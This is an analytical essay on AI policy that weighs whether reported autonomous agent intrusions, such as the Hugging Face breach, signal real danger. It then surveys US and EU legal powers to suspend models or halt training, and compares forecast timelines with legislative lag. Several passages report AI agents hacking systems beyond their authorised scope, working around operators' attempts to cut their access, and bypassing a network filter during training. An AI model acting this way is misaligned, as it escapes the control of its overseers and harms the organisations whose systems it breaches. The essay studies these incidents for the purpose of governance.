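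Booz Allen, a US government contractor, concludes that autonomous cyberattacks are already happening, because an AI completed every stage of an intrusion against a real company, Hugging Face. On this reading, the damage was limited because of the agents' goal, so it is a poor measure of their ability. The same skills could do far more harm if aimed at a hospital network. Booz Allen also cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, conducted almost entirely by AI, and reports that suspected Chinese state actors had used autonomous systems against several government bodies in an Asian country by mid-August. These cases support its conclusion better than the testing accidents do, since better laboratory security would not have prevented them. Booz Allen's urgency should be discounted somewhat, because it sells cyber services to the government and recommends that the government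 speed up AI-driven offence and defence.

The opposing reading is that the incidents were containment failures, in which operators gave capable agents hard goals and too much access, then failed to watch them. ITPro reports that monitoring and controls were lacking in all the documented cases, and the damage was mostly unauthorised access. Ordinary security rules could require isolated test networks, live monitoring and prompt notice to victims. AISI's response to its August incident supports this view. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the institute tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reassessing how it designs its tests. AISI resumed most evaluations within about two months. Haigh likewise argues that the tools and standards needed to counter attacks by outsiders already exist, and that only the urgency of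 using them is new.

The two readings predict different things:

| What to observe | If the danger has arrived | If these were containment failures |
|---|---|---|
| When operators intervene | Agents keep operating or regain access | Agents stop once operators cut their access |
| Where escapes happen | In well-isolated, closely monitored tests too | Almost only where controls are missing or misconfigured |
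| Rate per hour of agent use, after fixes | Steady or rising | Falling sharply |
| Deliberate attacks using AI | Lasting damage to well-defended targets | Familiar attacks on neglected systems |

The October incident partly supports both sides. Trajectory Labs had ordered its agents never to stop and left them a path to the internet, which fits the containment reading. But the agents also worked around the first attempts to restrict them, so cutting access may be harder than it sounds. On deliberate attacks, the NCSC's findings so far favour the containment reading, but Zero Energy suggests that this could change once attackers have unrestricted use of models as strong as Astra.

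The rate per hour of use would be the most informative of the four, but nobody outside the companies can calculate it. According to ITPro, the agent-related breaches under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic may number in the tens of thousands. Without knowing how many hours the agents ran and how serious each breach was, an outsider cannot tell whether that number reflects a widespread failure of control or many minor violations. A rising count would also be ambiguous, because the companies are running far more agents than a year ago and looking harder for violations.

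## What governments can do quickly, and on what legal basis

A government could take five kinds of measure against these dangers within days or weeks. The measures that would stop more have a weaker legal basis in the United States. In the table, "weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model.

| Measure | What it would stop | What it would leave untouched |
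|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reporting | Secrecy about dangerous test results and incidents | Every model and every training run |
| Compulsory testing before release | The release of a model that fails | Use inside the company, accidents during testing, models already public |
| An order withholding one model | Customers' access to that model | Its weights, its successors and rival models of similar strength |
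| A temporary halt to training above a set size | The largest new training runs | Existing models, smaller runs, developers abroad |
| A general moratorium | New advanced development in the country | Copies people have already downloaded, developers abroad |

### Reporting and testing

In October 2023, US President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report very large AI training runs and the results of their safety tests. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

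Some narrower reporting duties remain. Listed companies must report material cyber incidents within four business days, according to a reader's comment on a plan by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. California also requires quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risk posed by models that companies use internally. But companies can report only what they know. OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers of Hugging Face until 20 July, so no reporting deadline would have helped before then.

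The federal government relies on developers' cooperation to test AI models. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to design a voluntary framework by 1 August, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners. This part of the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to a clause quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Compulsory testing would therefore need a new statute or a broad reading of an existing one.

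It would also need testers. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the federal testing centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent leader. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If Congress made testing compulsory now, the centre probably could not examine every frontier model in 30 days, and companies would have reason to doubt its independence.

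### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

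In late June the department let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the Fable order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

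The order was an emergency response, although nobody had declared an emergency. It took effect at once, without public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed it and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

#### Whether a chatbot's answer is an export

The legal basis was shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter covered nearly all foreigners but cited a regulation about military intelligence users in specified countries, including Russia and China. The letter also cited a provision of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That provision fits better but still applies only to exports.

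Under the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. A user of Fable 5 receives answers to questions but never sees the model's weights or code. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls.

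The department could reply that a rival can learn a great deal by questioning a model. In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review counters this argument by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner that version as this kind of export.

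The House also seems to have doubted that current law covers remote access. In January it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. Rozenshtein thinks the House considered the bill necessary because the controls had not traditionally applied to online software. Legion Legaltech sued over the Fable order on 23 June, and the government lifted the order's controls a week later.

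#### What the order achieved

The two sides disagree about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the order was a last resort. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow trick that revealed a few minor vulnerabilities, which were already known and which other public models could also find. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the order prevented serious harm.

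Even on the government's account, the order covered very little. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Anthropic considered equally able to find those flaws, stayed available. Anthropic kept the weights and could continue training new models. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as chips that inspectors can track by serial number. That objection is strong for a model whose weights anyone can download, but weaker for Fable 5, because Anthropic ran it on servers it controlled and disabled it by midnight.

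The order had more effect as a way to pressure companies. Before the controls ended, Anthropic agreed to give federal authorities early access to its frontier models and to work with other companies on a common scale for rating the severity of safeguard failures. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate voluntarily. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the resulting arrangement a de facto licensing system and notes that the administration has not published the framework. Companies therefore have a strong reason to cooperate, but no public standard for when a model is safe enough.

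### The emergency statutes

An "is informed" letter can cut off access to a model, but a president who wanted to stop a company from training one would have to rely on other laws.

| Law | What it allows | Use on AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act (1976) | The president declares an emergency, which activates powers in other statutes | A 2023 declaration about sensitive technologies, including AI, in rival countries |
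| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | After a declaration, the president can block or regulate transactions with a foreign interest | Limits on American investment in some Chinese AI companies |
| Defense Production Act | The president can put defence orders first, allocate materials and collect information from industry | Compulsory reporting from 2023 to 2025 |
| "Good cause" exception in the Administrative Procedure Act | An agency can issue a rule without prior public comment | The Fable order did not need it, because export controls have their own exemption |

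A president who declared AI an emergency under the National Emergencies Act would have to name another statute that authorised each measure, because the Act itself gives the president no power over AI companies.

IEEPA is the broadest of those statutes for economic measures, but it applies to threats from abroad and to property or transactions in which foreigners have an interest. A president could more easily use it against a foreign customer than against an American company training a model in the United States. It also bars controls on "informational materials", a category that arguably includes Fable 5 and its answers, according to the Harvard Law Review.

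The Supreme Court narrowed IEEPA further in 2026, when it held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorise a president to impose tariffs. A commenter critical of the AI Futures plan takes this as a warning against any new use of an old emergency law, since the Court treated the lack of earlier examples as evidence against the president's reading. The warning is reasonable, but tariffs are a special case because the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. The ruling leaves more room for blocking foreign transactions, which IEEPA expressly allows.

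The same critic objects that presidents use the Defense Production Act to make factories produce more, so using it to make data centres do less would reverse its purpose. A president could partly answer this objection, because the act allows the president to allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defence, and an order could in principle redirect chips from one use to another. But Biden used the act only to collect information, which is a much smaller step than stopping work. A court would probably want clearer wording from Congress before accepting a halt.

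The good cause exception lets an agency skip public comment when comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", but it gives the agency no new powers. The agency must explain why the exception applies, and courts interpret it narrowly. An agency that had known about a risk for months would struggle to show that it had no time to ask for comments, so the exception suits a sudden discovery better than a steady rise in capability.

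### Halting or slowing training

The AI Futures Project wants the US government to "pace" American developers, or limit how fast they can advance the frontier. In one reader's summary, the plan would start with simple rules on how companies allocate computing power, build up the capacity to audit them, and move to rules based on risk once the government has institutions able to apply them. The project claims that the government could require pacing today with almost no preparation, though preparation would make it cheaper and more effective.

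Another proposal would let companies use an AI model in AI research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, nine months is two and a half doublings, so researchers would work with models whose time horizons were less than a fifth as long as those of the newest models. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would hold them back by less than one doubling. The nine-month wait would weaken the feedback loop in AI research much more, but people could still do the research themselves.

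A reader who has studied the nine-month rule raises two problems. Companies would accumulate stronger models without learning how they behave in real use, which could make releasing them later more dangerous. The end of training is also hard to define, because developers keep adjusting a model after the main run. If every adjustment restarted the nine-month period, companies might put off safety fixes, but if none did, they could keep improving a model that still counted as old.

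A halt on training above a set size has a similar weakness. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of capability every eight months. After two years, a company could stay within the limit and train a model that would once have needed eight times as much computing. A fixed limit therefore delays a capability without preventing it, and regulators would have to keep lowering the limit to stop the most capable models from improving. This matters less for a temporary halt, because methods would improve only a little in a few months.

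Whether the government could impose any of this today depends on whether that means having the legal authority or being able to make companies comply. The critic in the comments argues that no existing statute covers it, and that writing a rule would take years, with or without a new law. Another reader replies that the executive branch already gives AI companies orders without clear authority, and that Congress can pass a bill within days in an acute crisis. The Fable order partly supports this reply, because Anthropic objected but obeyed within hours. But that order deprived one company of two products for under three weeks. A halt of several months would hurt every American developer far more, giving them strong reason to ask a judge to block it.

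Inspectors would also need a legal right of entry. The plan's audits are modeled on METR's access to Anthropic, which Anthropic gave voluntarily and can withdraw. Bank examiners, as one commenter notes, have access by statute and can arrive unannounced. Without that power, regulators enforcing a pacing rule would have to rely on what the companies said they were training.

### Sanders's moratorium

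Sanders wants Congress to provide the legal authority by passing a law. His bill would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence and suspend the development of advanced AI until regulators had set safety requirements, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence. The government could break up companies that violated the law, and their executives could go to prison for decades.

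The suspension in Sanders's bill would make companies wait until the rules are ready, so a slow regulator would hold up the industry and whatever benefits it would have produced. Under most regulation, companies carry on in the meantime, and delay leaves the public unprotected instead. A new department would first have to hire staff and might need years to write its requirements. Supporters can reasonably see the wait as an advantage, because it would give companies a motive to help write good rules quickly.

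It is unclear what the ban on superintelligence would cover. TechRadar describes the bill as covering AI that exceeds the human brain in most functions or could threaten humanity. Computers already exceed people at many tasks, and experts disagree about which systems could threaten humanity. American courts can strike down a criminal law if people cannot tell what it forbids, so a ban that carries prison terms would need a testable threshold.

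The terminology has become confusing. In September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the two terms mean the same thing under the order for now. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress can adopt.

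A law limited to the United States would not bind developers elsewhere. TechRadar notes that without enforceable international agreements, foreign companies could keep building systems that the law barred American companies from building.

The bill's prospects are poor even after the Democrats' victory in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, give the party at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Ending debate on a contested bill takes 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to favour lighter rules. Sanders currently has neither the president's consent nor the many Republican votes he would need without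 it.

### The European Union's powers

The European Commission has a clearer legal basis for action against a model than any American agency has. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

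Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from a company and evaluate its model, with access to the source code if necessary. If the Commission finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the Act.

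These powers would have suited a case like Fable 5 better than American export controls did. The Commission could have examined the safeguards, and it would have had to give reasons that satisfied a court. But it would have needed more than an afternoon, because it must consult a board of national representatives before it evaluates a model. The powers are four months old, so it is too early to judge how quickly the Commission would use them in a crisis.

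However, they concern models on the European market and do not let the Commission halt a training run. An American company could withdraw a model from Europe and keep using it at home to build the next one. Before the EU adopted the act, Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) urged policymakers to explore an emergency brake on developing or deploying very capable AI, but the final act has no general brake on development.

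Verfassungsblog also recommended giving the Commission wide power to amend parts of the act without a full legislative procedure. The act includes some such powers. For example, the Commission can change the computing threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Being able to update the rules gives the Commission less need to improvise when the technology changes. It also partly addresses a weakness in the Commission's first proposal, from 2021, which did not even define general-purpose AI.

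### Limiting emergency powers before anyone uses them

Frazier worries that talk of catastrophic AI risk will get state and federal officials used to invoking emergency powers before any emergency occurs. Officials would then face less resistance each time they used them, and the powers might outlast the danger.

Experience outside AI partly supports this worry. The Mackinac Center's *Trump, Whitmer and the problem of emergency powers* (2026) recounts how Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, issued nearly 200 executive orders during the COVID-19 pandemic. After the state's supreme court ruled that her continuing emergency was illegal, state officials imposed similar restrictions under other laws. Trump likewise turned to other tariff laws after losing in the U.S. Supreme Court. The Mackinac Center took part in the case against Whitmer, so it is not neutral, but the sequence of events is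 clear.

Somin (2026) argues in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* that Congress should add limits on those powers now. The proposals, written with the legal scholar Joshua Braver, include short expiry periods, approval by Congress and closer review by judges, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). Sanders has supported similar limits, and The New Republic's *Congress Needs to Rein in Presidential Emergency Powers Now* lists him among the senators who backed bills to end any presidential emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to extend it. That is consistent with his position on AI, since he is asking Congress to act rather than asking the president to rule by decree.

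A 30-day limit would change less than either side might expect. It would not have affected the Fable order, which lasted 18 days and did not rely on a declared emergency. If emergency powers became harder to use, a president might rely even more on export letters, which are secret and have fewer safeguards. For AI, Frazier's concern therefore applies at least as much to ordinary national security statutes as to emergency laws.

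A government with no lawful way to act fast will probably act anyway, and do it badly, which is the answer to Frazier. Rozenshtein draws this lesson from the Fable order. He argues that if the federal government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models if it follows a fair and transparent statutory process. A single law could meet much of Frazier's concern if it granted a narrow power to suspend a model, required the government to publish its technical reasons, and ended each order after 30 days unless Congress or a court extended it.

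Such a law would still carry some of the risk that Frazier describes. A power created for rare catastrophes can become routine once officials have a standard procedure for using it, and a president could use it to punish a company. Rozenshtein notes that the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic and that the defence secretary publicly celebrated the Fable order. But existing export powers allow the same abuse with less scrutiny, so Congress would not remove that danger by leaving the law unchanged.

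### Voluntary commitments and company pauses

The Trump administration's main alternative is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the president and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document under which the companies will monitor their models during training and deployment, keep an internal team to check those controls, and accept outside audits. They specifically promise to prevent models from hacking or gaining unintended access to computer systems, the failure behind the summer's incidents.

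The government cannot enforce the accord. It may still acquire some legal weight, because Arnold & Porter point out that such commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that did not sign. If a model caused damage, a victim's lawyer could ask why the developer had done less than the accord describes. But that would happen only after the harm, and only if somebody sued.

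The companies have acted faster on their own. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused one kind of reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced a wider pause after an agent bypassed a network filter during training, the Press Trust of India reported. Days later, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests.

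These pauses went further than the Fable order because they stopped training as well as access. They also didn't require a court to decide whether a chatbot's answer is an export. The companies already knew which runs were dangerous, whereas an official would have needed weeks to find out. But each company chose what to stop and when to restart. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eight weeks after announcing the September pause, without needing any outside body to agree that the new safeguards were sufficient.

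A pause also hurts a company more when its rivals keep going. A company that stops for six weeks misses a little over a third of a doubling at the current pace, and it may lose customers permanently. Companies are therefore most likely to pause briefly, after an embarrassing incident, or when they expect others to do the same. The administration ran into the limits of voluntary action in June, when it asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. By Sacks's account, it turned to the export letter only after the company refused.

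## Comparing the time left with the time law takes

A government order can stop a model within hours, but most of what people want governments to do about AI would require ordinary legislation. The speed of AI progress justifies skipping that process only if a dangerous capability will arrive before an ordinary law could take effect. The time a law takes is easier to estimate than the time left before such a capability arrives, because legislatures have recently passed comparable laws and their dates are on record.

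### How long ordinary law takes

| Law | Proposed | Adopted | Main duties begin | Months from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US law forcing the sale of TikTok | March 2024 | April 2024 | January 2025 | 10 |
| California's SB 53, on frontier AI | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| New York's RAISE Act, on frontier AI | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |
| EU AI Act, first bans | April 2021 | May 2024 | February 2025 | 45 |
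| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025 | 51 |

These figures understate the response lag because they count from a bill's introduction rather than from when people recognise the problem. California's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The state took 23 months from the introduction of that bill until SB 53 took effect. But SB 53's main duties entered its text only in July 2025, less than six months before they took effect, which suggests that a legislature can write a law quickly when it has already spent a year arguing about the subject.

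SB 53 was also quick because it required little of developers. It makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, while SB 1047 would have required them to be able to shut a model down completely. Twelve months is therefore a realistic lag for a transparency law, but a law that could stop a training run would probably take longer.

The EU took longest. Its governments and parliament had to agree on a law covering uses from hiring software to medical devices, and ChatGPT appeared in the middle of the negotiations. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models 63 months after the law was proposed and a year after those duties began.

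In the United States, a federal statute often tells an agency to write the detailed rules, which adds a second delay. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. In 2012 it reported that federal workplace safety standards took more than seven years on average. The first sample is small, and workplace standards are notoriously slow, but both findings suggest that a new AI agency would be unlikely to have rules ready within a year.

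Congress can move faster when it writes the duty into the statute. The TikTok law went from introduction to signature in 50 days, without a declared emergency, and gave the app's owner 270 days to comply. But presidents can still delay such a law, as President Trump did by repeatedly postponing enforcement after the deadline passed.

An ordinary law with binding duties seems to take at least about a year. A law on frontier models that meets some resistance could plausibly take two years, and one that depends on new federal rules could plausibly take four or more.

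### How much time is left

The time left follows from the formula in the opening section, with time horizons in place of scores:

time left = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

The table below starts from GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours in September 2026. The fast column uses Faisal's reported doubling time of 3.6 months. The slow column uses METR's doubling time for the whole period since 2019, 196 days (6.4 months), to show what would happen if the recent surge faded.

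| Target horizon (50% success) | Doublings | Fast rate | Slow rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 months: April 2027 | 13 months: October 2027 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 months: May 2028 | 36 months: September 2029 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 7.2 | 26 months: November 2028 | 46 months: July 2030 |

The count starts in September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra, so four months will have passed by the time a bill is introduced in January 2027. If that bill moved as quickly as SB 53, it would take effect in January 2028, after the working-month date at either rate but about four months before the working-year date at the fast rate. With New York's lag, it would take effect in November 2028, six months after the working-year date at the fast rate and ten months before the one at the slow rate. A federal rule that took four years would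 miss every date in the table.

Starting from METR's May lower bound of 16 hours instead of 40 hours adds only 1.3 doublings, which take about five months at the fast rate and eight at the slow one.

Acceleration matters about as much. If the first doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, a working year would be about 16 months away instead of 20. It would arrive in January 2028, the same month as the quick law, leaving no margin.

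#### Which horizon would be dangerous

Nobody knows which time horizon, if any, marks the start of serious danger. A working month and a working year are round numbers, and no experiment has tied either to a catastrophe. The AI Futures Project has tried hardest to link a time horizon to a dangerous milestone. It calls this milestone the automated coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director, had thought this would need an 80% horizon of three years. In April he cut the figure to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

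Dividing the target by three removes 1.6 doublings. At the four-month doubling time Kokotajlo was using, his change of mind alone brought the milestone forward by about six months, half the time California needed for SB 53. By August the group had less confidence in the whole approach. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

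Reversing the calculation avoids choosing a target. It then gives the horizon that models would have reached by the day a bill introduced in January 2027 took effect. The law comes in time only if the danger begins above that horizon.

| Response lag | Horizon on that day, fast rate | Horizon on that day, slow rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | about 5 working months | about 6 working weeks |
| 22 months | about 3 working years | about 4 working months |
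| 48 months | over 400 working years | about 5.6 working years |

A horizon of 400 working years has no practical meaning and mainly shows that nobody should extend a trend line for four years at this rate. The two upper rows are more useful, though Cotra's doubts about horizons longer than a few weeks apply to them too. Anyone who thinks an AI able to do three months of unsupervised work would be dangerous should expect even the quickest law to come too late at the fast rate, but in time at the slow one.

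The lag also affects what lawmakers can sensibly put into a bill, because a fixed test named in a law would probably be out of date by the time the law took effect. Over an 18-month process, the horizon grows 32-fold at the fast rate and about sevenfold at the slow one. If lawmakers required tests suited to week-long tasks, models could do nearly eight months of work by the time those tests came into force, or seven weeks of work at the slow rate.

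Two kinds of evidence change the estimate of the time left, in opposite directions. Evidence on cyberattacks shortens it, because the horizon may already be long enough for them. GPT-6 Astra solved the UK's hardest test network, and if freely downloadable models stay as far behind the frontier as they are now, attackers could have unrestricted use of similar skills between January and March 2027. No law in the first table imposed duties that soon after it was proposed, so the time left for this danger is shorter than the lag even if general progress stops tomorrow.

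The other is performance on real work. The success rates that OpenAI published in November imply a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours on its researchers' own tasks, with a doubling time of about five months. At that rate, the horizon would reach a working month after 6.2 doublings, or 31 months, in May 2029, and a working year in about four years. A law with New York's lag would take effect before either date. But if the horizon on real work began to double every 3.6 months, as METR's measure does, it would reach a working month in under two years.

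Whether ordinary law has enough time depends on the harm. It probably does, if legislators start soon, for harms that would require an AI to work reliably and unsupervised for months on messy problems. Ordinary law is already late for attacks that an attacker can repeat and whose success a program can check.

### What forecasters expect

Some forecasters predict directly when dangerous systems will arrive, without using time horizons. The most alarming recent forecast is the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November. They count AI as a superhuman researcher roughly when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. All six authors think AI will probably reach that point in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35 to 65% chance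 that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Their simpler methods extend different trends and give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs in which AI has already made progress 1.7 times as fast. The median is later if they also require a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them rely on the same year of data from Anthropic. One also depends on METR's uncertain estimate of how much of the acceleration AI caused. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that training compute was not the cause, but companies also spend on staff, data and experiments.

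Another method assumes steady growth in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. It is the more cautious kind of extrapolation because it does not depend on AI accelerating progress any further. But models look weakest at research taste, as METR found when it asked them to design evaluations. They could still improve quickly, but a straight line through a few estimates of their taste is weak evidence that they will.

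Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts the direction of the new forecast but not its size. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, speaking for himself, goes further than the AI Futures Project in seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or a government is overthrown.

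Such statements come from a small community whose members influence one another, so they should not be treated as independent judgements. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even in this community, most people expect the extreme risks to arrive in a few years rather than a few months, though they take seriously the possibility that they will arrive in 2027.

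A broader panel expects much slower progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs large surveys of predictions, asked its experts when artificial general intelligence would exist. Under its demanding definition, AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction.

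The definition explains part of the gap between 2027 and 2050, since a company could automate AI research long before AI outperformed every lawyer and accountant. But the white-collar automation that Lifland and colleagues consider 35 to 65% likely before 2028 is at least as demanding as the panel's definition, so the two groups also disagree about how soon AI will get there. The institute surveyed its panel in April and May, before Astra and METR's assessment, and nobody has published the panel's reaction to either.

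If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in mid-2027, a bill introduced in January that moved as quickly as SB 53 would still come about six months too late. If general intelligence arrives in 2050, legislatures would have time to repeat the EU's process four times. But a median forecast of 2050 is a poor reason to relax, because an expert can hold it and still see a real chance of arrival before 2030. AI could also help someone attack a power grid before it can outperform people in every profession.

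### How earlier forecasts fared

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. They estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they revised that figure to about 75%. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

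The scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, but the best model reached 74.5%. It slightly underestimated OpenAI's annualised revenue, which reached about $20 billion rather than the predicted $18 billion. Forecasters in a separate survey also expected too much on SWE-bench, and they underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

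The project's grade on time horizons depends on which of its predictions is used. The 80% horizon grew almost exactly as fast as in a central run of the project's original model, but only two-thirds as fast as in the curve the project published. The published graph contained an error, so a reader who trusted it in 2025 would have expected much faster progress than the model predicted.

Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in February that at 65% of the scenario's predicted pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, they moved that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. One of the measures behind schedule at the time was how much AI speeds up AI research. By November, METR's estimate of that speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario.

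The project's newer model forecast the same quantity badly. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. Lifland and colleagues treat this mainly as a failure of the model, though they could not settle on an explanation. Because the result seemed so unlikely in advance, there is also some reason to doubt the measurement. METR would not have been surprised by a total speedup of 1.3 times, and if AI caused 80% of that increase, AI's contribution would be a speedup of only about 1.24 times.

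This uncertainty also affects how accurate Ryan Greenblatt's forecast looks. Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. That was far too low if METR's central estimate is correct, but right if the true figure is at the low end of METR's range.

Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026 may have been too low and her March guess of over 100 hours too high, since Astra's horizon already exceeds the first but is well below the second. However, a model released in the last days of December would reach about 86 hours on METR's current trend, so the March guess could still turn out close.

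Broad panels have underestimated the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The UK AI Security Institute's prediction about its hardest cyber range was also too cautious. In 2025 the more excited forecasters generally expected faster progress on benchmarks than occurred, but in 2026 most of the published forecasts that missed have been too slow. This is a reason to give forecasts of short timelines more weight than they deserved a year ago, but two years of mixed results are not enough to show that one group has the better method.

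The forecasts also change quickly compared with the time it takes to pass laws that might depend on them. In August Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of the group, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%. Twelve weeks later he and his colleagues thought 2027 likely, mostly because of one report whose key evidence the public cannot see. The forecast had moved by more than a year, which is longer than California took to pass SB 53 and bring it into force. If later data showed that METR's estimate was too high, the forecast could move back just as far before Congress finished a bill based on it.

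## Indicators that separate rapid progress from slow progress

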